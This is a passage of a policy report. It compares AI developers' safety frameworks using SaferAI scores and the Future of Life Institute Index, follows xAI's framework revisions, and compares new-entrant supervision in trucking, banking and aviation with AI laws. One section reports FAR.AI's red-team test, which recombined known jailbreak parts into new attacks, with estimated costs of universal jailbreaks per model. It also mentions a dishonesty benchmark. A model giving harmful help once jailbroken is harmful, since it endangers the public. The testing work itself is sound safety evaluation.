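Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it covers it sparsely, 50% if it covers it decently but with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Saying the company "may" do something scores lower than saying it "will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked everything for consistency.

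The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI deliberately set a standard that no AI company meets yet, so the scores shouldn't be read as exam marks. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed, and none reached 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would tolerate.

The scores for the separate groups are often more informative than the total. xAI's overall score of 16% is close to the median, but its framework describes dangers fairly well and commits the company to very little. It scored above the median on identifying and analysing risks and got 5% on treating them, the lowest score of the 12.

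Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working. The table compares the old and new wording.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A substantial speed-up, "e.g. 2x", over the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial speed-up over "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind's oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
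| xAI's outside testing | Qualified external teams will attack the safeguards | xAI may show unredacted documents to vetted external teams |
| xAI's response to an imminent threat | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement if it decides that this is warranted |

In each row, an outsider could tell if the company broke the earlier promise but would struggle to tell if it broke the later one. One company is a new entrant and the other is among the oldest frontier developers. Neither gave clear reasons for the changes, although both had promised in Seoul to explain such updates. Their internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved. An assessor should ask for the previous version of any framework and compare the verbs.

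SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 generously.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The Institute collected public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then used this evidence to grade the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores. An A is worth 4.0,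 a C 2.0 and an F 0.

The table shows the grades alongside SaferAI's scores and the year each organisation was founded. It includes every company in either rating and every Seoul signatory.

| Organisation | Founded | SaferAI's score | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 33% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 2018 | 24% | Not covered |
| Meta | 2004 | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
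| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 1975 | 18% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 1994 | 18% | Not covered |
| xAI | 2023 | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Nvidia | 1993 | 16% | Not covered |
| Magic | 2022 | 11% | Not covered |
| Naver | 1999 | 10% | Not covered |
| Cohere | 2019 | 8% | Not covered |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 2019 | No framework | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | No framework | D- (0.87) |
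| DeepSeek | 2023 | No framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 2023 | No framework | F (0.33) |
| 01.AI | 2023 | No framework | Not covered |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | No framework | Not covered |
| MiniMax | 2021 | No framework | Not covered |
| TII | 2020 | No framework | Not covered |
| Samsung Electronics | 1969 | On-device framework only | Not covered |
| IBM | 1911 | Governance summary only | Not covered |

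(One passage of the Index gives OpenAI a C+, but its table of grades has a C.)

The two ratings rank the five companies they share in nearly the same order. In both, Anthropic and OpenAI lead and xAI comes last of the five; only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The ratings aren't fully independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the area on safety frameworks, though the Institute's own panel did the grading.

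The Index is almost no help in assessing security debt. The Institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. A developer could therefore keep its C grade even if its weights were unprotected, as long as nobody found out.

### Do newer companies score lower?

A rank correlation is a rough measure of whether newer companies score higher or lower. It compares each company's place in a list ordered by founding year with its place in a list ordered by score. It is +1 if the newer company always scores higher, -1 if it always scores lower, and about 0 if age and score are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6S / (n³ − n), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two places. For SaferAI's 12 companies, S is 281, which gives 1 − 1,686/1,716, or about 0.02.

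| Companies included | Rank correlation between founding year and score |
|---|---|
| SaferAI's 12 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus the six that published nothing, counted as zeros | -0.5 |
| The same 18, plus IBM and Samsung, also counted as zeros | -0.2 |
| The Index's nine | -0.5 |
| The Index without Anthropic | -0.7 |
| The Index without xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | +0.5 |

(Ties need a small correction, which all the rows after the first include. Dating Google DeepMind from Google's founding in 1998 moves neither rating's figure by more than 0.1.)

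Among the 12 companies with a framework, age and score are unrelated. But SaferAI could only score frameworks that exist, which leaves out the six signatories that did not meet the most basic requirement, publishing one. All six were founded in 2019 or later. If they are counted as zeros, newer companies clearly tend to score lower.

IBM and Samsung, the two oldest signatories, also didn't publish the kind of framework they had promised. Scoring them as zero too removes more than half of the apparent effect. Zero is probably too harsh, since both published something. If SaferAI had given each a few per cent, the figure would be about -0.3. The result depends heavily on the scores of two companies that hardly anyone considers frontier developers.

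The Index's correlation between newer companies and lower grades depends on xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which were all founded in 2023 and all got an F. Among the other six, newer companies do better, mainly because Anthropic is the newest and ranks first.

Samples this small can't support firm conclusions. A correlation of 0.02 among 12 companies is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about -0.6 and +0.6. For the Index, randomly shuffling the nine scores would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. For SaferAI's list with the six zeros added, it would do so only about one time in 25. However, this is the most striking result from several reasonable ways to count, and it disappears when two companies are added.

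These calculations also treat the companies as a random sample, which they aren't. The Seoul signatories volunteered. The Institute chose companies with highly capable models, made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one, and kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though it no longer had a top-ten model.

Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that youth was the cause. Of the six signatories without a framework, five publish the weights of their models and three are Chinese. The sixth, Inflection, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit and may have had little frontier work left for a framework to cover.

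Newer companies do not always score below older ones in these ratings. Anthropic scores higher than companies several times its age, and Naver, founded in 1999, scores below both xAI and Magic. The ratings do not show whether new entrants do somewhat worse on average.

### The same companies at the same age

METR introduced the idea of such a framework only in 2023, so no developer could have published one much earlier. Anthropic was about two and a half years old when it published its framework, and OpenAI was about eight when it followed three months later. This age gap is therefore weak evidence that younger developers adopt such policies faster.

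A more useful comparison is what each company had done within three years of its founding. Anthropic had a framework by then, and so did xAI, which published a draft just before its second anniversary and a final version about six months later. Magic, an American coding company founded in 2022, had one by March 2025. Mistral reached its third anniversary in the spring of 2026 without one. DeepSeek had none either when the Institute stopped collecting evidence, a few weeks before the company's third anniversary. Small, young companies can evidently write a framework, so age is a poor excuse for not having one.

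xAI also had an easier task than Anthropic. By February 2025 it could copy from several published frameworks, whereas Anthropic had to work out the format as it went along.

The Index also allows a rough comparison of companies' grades at similar ages. Its first edition, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C when the company was nearly four years old. xAI was a little over three when it got its F. The Index has changed since 2024, but not enough to explain the gap.

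### xAI's framework, version by version

xAI has published four main versions of its framework in about 16 months, which makes it the best-documented new entrant.

| Date | Numeric limits | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a virology test | Applies only to future models that xAI was not yet developing |
| August 2025 | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | "May" replaces "would" in many places |
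| December 2025 | The same two | Adopts the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 |
| June 2026 | None in its rules for accepting risk | Promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and adds manipulation as a risk |

xAI met the Paris deadline with xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which first appeared on 10 February, the day the summit opened. The draft listed benchmarks for dangerous knowledge, with an example limit for each, and promised an updated version within three months. Some of the examples were strict. The limit of 15% on the virology test compared with 22% for expert virologists and 35% for the best models of the time. Grok would have had to refuse many of the questions or get them wrong.

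The update took six months rather than three. In the meantime, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a broken commitment to share test results. That slightly overstates what the draft promised, since it only listed test results among the things xAI "may publish". xAI more clearly breached the Seoul commitments, in which it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations.

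The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out in August, at about the same time as xAI's first model card. It contained none of the draft's limits on dangerous knowledge. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 had already exceeded the example limits for hacking ability. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI dropped the limits for that reason, since they were only placeholders.

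The August version still had two thresholds, both for how Grok behaves rather than what it knows. The limit on restricted questions was reasonably strict, but xAI uses a private set of questions, so outsiders can't check it. The limit on dishonesty was very loose, because a model that lied in 49% of the tests in the MASK benchmark would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the risk it was supposed to cover.

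Later versions are mixed. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 December 2025) was partly a response to the Californian law. The August version had focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The new version covers smaller disasters, because the law's definition starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. xAI also resumed publishing model cards. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and manipulation.

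xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. It follows the structure of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI commits itself in it to a written security goal that covers insiders and state-backed attackers as well as criminals. It is longer and more orderly than its predecessors. But xAI promises to proceed only if a model's risks are "acceptable", without giving a number that would settle whether they are. A reader who compared only the length and tone of the four versions would conclude that xAI had steadily improved. On checkable limits, it got worse.

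Over the same period, xAI fell in the Future of Life Institute's Index from fourth of eight with a D in December 2025 to seventh of nine with an F in July 2026. The fall in rank exaggerates the change, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overtook xAI even though their own scores fell.

The fall in score, from 1.17 to 0.65, is harder to dismiss. The Institute had added indicators for major incidents and military use, but in an area where xAI already had an F, so they can explain only about a tenth of a point. xAI also skipped the survey this time, which probably lowered its score. Its June framework came too late to count. The remaining decline is weak evidence against the hope that new entrants catch up as they age, since it covers only one company over seven months.

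### FAR.AI's test of four models

Outsiders can test whether a model has the strong safeguards a framework promises. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tested four leading models in July 2026. It broke known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software that recombined them into new attacks. It then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons.

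*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on a search for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. For each model, it estimates how much an attacker with the researchers' software would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
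| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all fields; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Grok, the only model from a new entrant, did worst. Google is one of the oldest developers and has far more money than xAI, but testers also broke its model for less than the price of a cheap phone. With only one new entrant in the test, nobody can tell whether Grok's weakness is related to xAI's age.

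The test offers some support for the ratings. SaferAI and the Index both rank the four companies in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, and the costs follow the same order apart from a tie at the top. A random ranking would fit the costs this well one time in 12. The gaps between companies match less well. Google DeepMind's Index score of 2.01 is much closer to OpenAI's 2.28 than to xAI's 0.65, but its safeguards were much closer to xAI's.

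xAI's own limit shows how much depends on the method. Until June 2026, its framework allowed Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. FAR.AI's jailbreaks got answers to more than three in four. Both figures could be accurate, because the questions were different and xAI doesn't specify how hard its testers try to get past the safeguards. A reader who saw only the first number would think that Grok was well protected. An assessor should ask whether a developer's published refusal rate includes jailbreaks, and whose.

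The dollar figures apply to one set of tools, and FAR.AI says an expert could often find many more jailbreaks than its software did. For the two strongest models, the result shows only that these particular attacks failed. FAR.AI also argues that developers already have defences against every attack that worked, and it has proposed a minimum standard on that basis.

### Reviewers' values and weakened pledges

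Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. That concern affects the grades. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the total, and one information-sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company that disagrees loses marks for its opinion, however carefully it runs its tests.

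A reader who cares mainly about present harms can ignore the existential safety grades. That would raise the overall grades more than it would change the ranking, since the six lowest-ranked companies all got an F in that area.

Mistral objected on different grounds, telling Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls that suit them. That is a fair point about safeguards after release, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Meta wrote one while it was publishing the weights of its Llama models, and Mistral had promised one in Seoul.

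The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four established developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic removed its pledge in version 3 of its framework, published in February 2026, too late to be included in SaferAI's scores. It published a long explanation, which is more than Google DeepMind or xAI did for their changes. One reviewer still thought that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

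Several of the remaining commitments depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's framework lets it weigh how much risk a model adds to what rivals have already released. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it stops applying once another company's model can do the same. Such clauses make some sense for a single company, because pausing alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead. But if every developer adopts them, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. The Seoul commitments make no exception based on what competitors do.

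DeepSeek and Mistral don't appear on the list of companies that weakened their pledges, because they had no framework to weaken. Ranking developers by weakened pledges would therefore favour those that never made any, much as counting published incidents favours companies that don't look for incidents.

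## How trucking, banking and aviation supervise new companies

There are too few frontier AI developers to show whether new companies are less safe than old ones. American trucking has hundreds of thousands of companies and American banking has thousands, so their records are a better test. Aviation has fewer companies, but investigators study its accidents in unusual depth.

Newcomers may do worse because they are inexperienced, small or growing fast. The cause affects when a regulator should supervise them more closely. Extra supervision for inexperience can end after a few years, but a small company may need it for as long as it stays small, and a fast-growing one may need it at any age.

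| Industry | What a US company does before it starts | Extra supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trucking | Registers and buys insurance | 18 months of monitoring and one safety audit |
| Banking | Gets a charter, deposit insurance and approval of its business plan | Three years (seven from 2009 to 2016) of more frequent examinations and higher capital |
| Aviation | Satisfies two agencies about its managers, money, manuals and aircraft | Special reviews if the regulator sees problems |

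### Trucking: 18 months and one audit

About 34,000 new truck and bus companies a year entered interstate business between 2011 and 2015, according to *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017) from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). The agency monitors their roadside inspections for 18 months. It also audits each company, usually after at least three months, so that there are records to examine. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), auditors check drivers' qualifications and hours, vehicle maintenance, accident records, and drug and alcohol testing.

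A company automatically fails its audit for any of 16 kinds of violation. For 14 of them, such as operating without insurance or knowingly using a driver without a valid licence, one occurrence is enough. The other two, missing records of drivers' hours and missing periodic vehicle inspections, count only if they affect at least 51% of the records examined. A company that fails loses its registration unless it fixes the problems within 60 days, or 45 if it carries passengers or hazardous materials. In 2015, 82% of audited companies passed. The audits are cheap, at about $1,100 each based on the 2016 budget of $32 million.

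Four government studies compare the crash rates of new and established carriers: the Federal Highway Administration's 1999 brief *New Entrant Safety Research*; Wright's *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat* (2000); FMCSA's 2017 report; and a 2024 FMCSA analysis described in FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse*.

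| Study | Who it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FHWA | Carriers of different ages, in 23,575 reviews | 0.76 crashes per million miles for the youngest group and 0.67 for the oldest, with no steady fall in between |
| Wright | Carriers with at least two crashes | 47.7% of new carriers had crash rates in the worst group, against 23.7% of experienced ones |
| FMCSA | All carriers in 2015 | 3.31 crashes per 100 vehicles for new carriers, 2.10 for others |
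| FreightWaves | Carriers that had recently completed the 18 months, and established ones with similar fleets | Twice as many crashes per 100 vehicles for the newer carriers |

Wright's design exaggerates the gap because it leaves out small, careful companies. Most new carriers have only one or two trucks, so a new carrier needed about one crash per truck to be included in the comparison.

The 2024 analysis is the best evidence on age because small size can't explain its result. Size may also matter, since FreightWaves' *FMCSA crash data highlights growing safety concerns* (2025) reports that midsize fleets have far more crashes per driver than large ones. None of these studies measured how fast the carriers were growing.

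Even the 2024 comparison doesn't show that companies get safer with experience. If the worst companies close in their first few years, established carriers will look safer as a group even if no company improves. Some "new" carriers are also old ones that have registered again to hide a bad record. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found signs of this at 1,136 carriers in 2010. Compared with 6% of other new applicants, 18% of those with such signs were involved in severe crashes. But these applicants were only about 3% of newcomers, too few to explain a doubled crash rate.

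It is harder to tell whether the programme helps. In 2014, inspectors found violations serious enough to take a driver or vehicle off the road in 29.6% of inspections during carriers' first month and 22.6% during their eighteenth, compared with 15.7% for established carriers. FMCSA counts the drop among new carriers as an improvement, but some of it may come from bad carriers leaving. The law requires an audit of every new carrier, so there is also no unaudited group to compare them with. Crash rates among new carriers as a whole did not improve.

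In FHWA's older data, too, violations fell with carrier age but crashes did not. Carriers in their first year had 129 serious safety-management violations per 1,000 drivers, and those over eight years old had about three. Some of that fall may reflect company size, because one violation at a two-driver company raises the rate 500 times as much as one at a company with 1,000 drivers.

FMCSA asked Congress in 2017 to stop requiring an audit of every new carrier, so that it could concentrate on those with bad roadside inspection records. A bad record was a much stronger warning of crashes than being new. New carriers that had at least half their drivers or vehicles ordered off the road, over three or more inspections in 90 days, had 7.1 crashes per 100 vehicles, more than three times the rate of established carriers.

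Better evidence supports training companies before or soon after they start operating. FMCSA's *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015) describes a trial in which 221 new carriers in Montana got half a day of individual instruction. Those that also completed the recommended homework, filling in the paperwork for the audit, did better on every safety measure than a control group of new carriers in nearby states. The carriers that did the homework may have been more careful to begin with, but even those that skipped it had significantly fewer crashes than the control group.

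The likely reason is that many new carriers don't know the rules. According to FMCSA, 99% of them have fewer than 15 vehicles and are too small to employ a safety professional. In 2012 Congress ordered a written exam for applicants, with a deadline of April 2014. FMCSA still hadn't proposed one by mid-2026, when FreightWaves reported that the latest target was November.

### Banking: a risk that peaks late

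A new US bank needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers if the bank fails. For its first three years, examiners visit more often and the bank has limited freedom to depart from its approved business plan, according to BankRegReports, a data vendor. It must also hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

The best study of new banks, DeYoung's *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?* (2000), followed 1,664 banks chartered between 1980 and 1985 and 2,047 small established banks for 14 years. The new banks were small too, so size can't account for much of the difference between the two groups. The statistical model estimates separately whether a bank will ever fail and, if so, when.

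At first, new banks fail less often than established ones, because they start with plenty of capital and their loans haven't had time to go bad. Fast growth, low profits and bad loans then reduce that capital. After about five years new banks are as likely to fail as established ones, and after about seven years they are twice as likely. Rapid growth makes both new and established banks more likely to fail.

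A three-year period of extra supervision therefore ends before the most dangerous years. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, new banks failed at more than twice the rate of small established ones, according to the National Law Review. The FDIC responded in 2009 by extending the period to seven years for many state-chartered banks.

Rapid growth and risky lending contributed to these failures. A lawyer told American Banker in 2008 that a fair number of the start-ups "grew very rapidly without having any infrastructure to handle it". Alpha Bank and Trust had grown to $383 million in assets when it failed at two years old. An FDIC working paper, reported by American Banker, found that new banks also took on riskier assets, such as commercial property loans. Still, older banks accounted for most of the failures during the crisis. Start-ups founded since 2002 made up nearly a fifth of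 about 400 failures, according to American Banker's *In Startup Banks of the 2000s, Roadmap for De Novo Future*.

After the change, bank openings fell from an average of 153 a year in 1990–2008 to about eight a year in 2009–2023, according to Banking Strategist's *De Novo Bank Chartering Trends*. Vedder Price's *Phoenix Rising* reports only 30 applications for deposit insurance from 2011 to 2017, six of which the FDIC had approved. Too few banks have opened to show whether seven years of supervision made them safer.

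The longer period probably wasn't the main reason bank openings collapsed. The collapse began in a deep recession, and openings didn't return to their old level after the FDIC went back to three years in April 2016. Even if all of the roughly 120 openings between 2009 and 2023 had come after 2017, they would have averaged only 20 a year.

### Aviation: ValuJet outgrew its controls

Airlines face the strictest entry test of the three. In the United States, the Department of Transportation checks that a new airline has competent managers, a record of obeying the law, and enough money to cover three months of normal operations without revenue. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately reviews the airline's manuals, training and maintenance, and observes flights that carry no paying passengers.

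ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, passed these tests and started flying in October 1993. It used old aircraft, hired contractors for heavy maintenance and grew from two planes to about 50 in under three years. In the first five weeks of 1996 it had four incidents, including a hard landing and a plane that skidded on ice. Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* reports that the FAA then began a 120-day special review.

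On 29 February the FAA told ValuJet to get approval before adding any aircraft or routes. The aviation reporter Ramon Lopez found from documents released after the crash that neither the FAA nor ValuJet had made this requirement public, and that ValuJet had presented its slower growth as its own decision. In April, the transportation secretary was still praising the "explosive growth" of new airlines, according to Time.

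On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB (1997), which investigates US transport accidents, examined the airline, its maintenance contractor SabreTech and the FAA. According to Lopez's summary, it found failures at all three. The fire began in oxygen generators that SabreTech had not properly prepared or identified before handing them over as cargo. ValuJet had not monitored SabreTech's standards, and the FAA had not acted on a 1988 recommendation for smoke detectors and fire protection in cargo holds like the one where the fire began.

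AIN's *Are We Doomed To Repeat Past Mistakes?*, a column written 20 years later, attributes many of ValuJet's problems to growing beyond what it could oversee. That is plausible, but one crash can't show whether growth or youth was responsible, since ValuJet had been growing fast since it began. Small size is a poor explanation for an airline with 50 aircraft. The unprotected cargo hold was unrelated to the airline's age and would have been just as dangerous at an older one.

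The FAA had spotted the problem with ValuJet's growth ten weeks before the crash. Its limit on expansion stopped the airline from taking on more than it could manage, but did not by itself address the 50 aircraft and the contractors ValuJet already had. Three days after the crash, the FAA's head told a Senate committee that there was "no grey area" between safe and unsafe airlines, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA later grounded ValuJet until October over maintenance problems that, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported, had plagued it long before the crash.

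### What carries over to AI developers

Supervision that responds to growth would also suit AI developers. Banks need permission to depart from their business plans, and the FAA made ValuJet ask before adding aircraft. An AI developer's growth is just as easy to measure, in staff, computing power or customers. The banking evidence suggests monitoring growth at established companies too, and Anthropic's two leaks within a week in 2026 are consistent with this. But a limit on growth should come with a deadline for fixing problems in the company's existing operations. ValuJet's limit apparently had no such deadline.

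The practice of checking how a company supervises its contractors also applies to AI developers. A mistake by ValuJet's contractor SabreTech killed the airline's passengers, and weaknesses at the contractors Mercor and Irregular affected several AI developers at once.

A short list of violations that mean automatic failure would also be easy to copy. It could include a database open to the internet or a leaked key that still works after a warning. Such a first screen takes little effort, but trucking gives little reason to expect that passing it will prevent serious accidents. Truck inspectors know which roadside results go with more crashes because they have thousands of crashes to compare, but nobody has shown which warning signs predict a serious failure at an AI developer.

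Such evidence is slow to collect because there are few AI developers. Suppose established developers average one serious incident a year each and new ones average 57% more, the same gap as in FMCSA's 2015 figures. With six new and four established developers, it would take about 14 years of complete records to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and by then the new developers would no longer be new.

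Bank-style capital requirements would work poorly for AI developers. Capital protects depositors because a bank's losses are mostly financial and the FDIC can repay customers after a failure. If thieves use a stolen model to help make a biological weapon, the victims may have no connection with the developer, and money can't undo the harm. Capital also gives owners something to lose, but they can lose no more than the value of the company, however much damage its models do.

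Trucking regulators audit a new company after it starts operating. They can let it operate and learn from its first bad inspections because one small trucking company can do only limited damage in a few months. This approach is a poor fit for the worst AI risks. Aviation regulators test a company before it carries passengers, which is closer to what AI needs. An AI developer would have to be tested before it holds valuable model weights.

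Training would probably help new AI companies less than it helped new trucking companies in Montana. New trucking companies often don't know the rules, but the founders of new AI companies often come from older ones, as at Safe Superintelligence. These AI companies are more likely to lack time, staff or willingness than knowledge.

Waiting for new developers to mature is also risky. Older trucking companies and banks seem safer partly because bad ones have closed. An AI developer with billions of dollars in investment can survive many failures that would bankrupt a small trucking company, so its bad practices may last much longer. Any provisional period for AI developers should therefore end when the company has shown that its controls work, however long that takes.

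## Which new developers current and proposed laws reach

American state laws set a new AI developer's obligations largely by the training compute of its models and its annual revenue. The EU's AI Act mainly uses compute, and China's rules use neither measure. A young company with plenty of funding but little revenue can therefore have very few obligations in California but many in the EU.

### California, New York, the EU and China

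California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and companies under the same control together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definitions almost word for word. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

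The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security for these models, and developers that don't sign it must show another way that they comply with the Act.

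| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, review it yearly and justify major changes within 30 days | Same | Code signatories complete one within four weeks of notifying the Commission |
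| Security | Large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights | Same | Adequate protection for the model and its hardware |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
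| Developers below the revenue threshold | A short transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower protection | A short transparency report and incident reports | Same duties, with simpler ways for small firms to comply |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement every two years that names their main owners and contacts. These developers pay a share of the supervising office's costs, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day a statement is missing.

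Neither state sets a minimum level of security. A large developer must describe its security practices and follow its own framework, so it can comply even if that framework is weak. It must report the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, or contributes to a catastrophe. Nobody would have had to report the LLaMA or Miqu leaks under these rules. The EU's Code is stricter on security. It gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, and requires a security goal that covers threats from insiders as well as outside criminals.

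Among the new entrants, Mistral signed the whole EU Code of Practice in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral therefore needs a safety framework for any model above the EU's threshold. It has published none, but the Code doesn't always require publication, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has written one.

A start-up with 100 employees, billions in the bank and no sales can qualify for the Code's simpler options for small firms. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 employees and either revenue of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million.

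DeepSeek and Z.ai are also subject to Chinese law, which applies mainly to companies that offer a service to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots capable of influencing public opinion to people in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessment mostly covers illegal or politically unwelcome content. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, far sooner than California requires. These rules apply equally to start-ups and to Alibaba, but they don't require a framework for catastrophic risks, and the chatbot rules exempt models used only within a company.

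### Billions in funding and no revenue

The revenue threshold leaves a large gap in the coverage of new developers. Safe Superintelligence, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as a $32 billion company, had shown no product by late August 2026. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it will be a frontier developer under California law but not a large frontier developer.

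Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish safety staff who report dangers. When it releases a model, it would have to publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It wouldn't need a safety framework, a description of its security or a published risk assessment. SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers that ignore their duties, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

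The gap is worst for a company that doesn't release its model. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but smaller developers don't have to, even if they have no customers and all their use is internal. The EU rules don't fill this gap, because they generally don't apply until a company puts a model on the European market.

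California's revenue test also lags behind a company's growth, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a start-up has no revenue in 2026, passes $500 million in February 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. California will not treat it as large until January 2028. For more than ten months after passing $500 million, it can have a popular model and a fast-growing staff without being subject to any of the duties on frameworks or security.

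Affiliates' revenue counts towards a developer's total, so a parent company's revenue can make a new developer count as large. SpaceX owns xAI, for example, so its revenue is included in xAI's total. SpaceX's share prospectus lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among xAI's regulatory risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny* (2026). But an investor that doesn't control a start-up isn't an affiliate, so a billion-dollar investment from a technology giant doesn't by itself make the start-up large.

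New York originally had a better test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the first version of the RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with one of $100 million in compute costs, which a developer with no revenue can spend. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. The change made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it lets well-funded newcomers avoid most of the duties.

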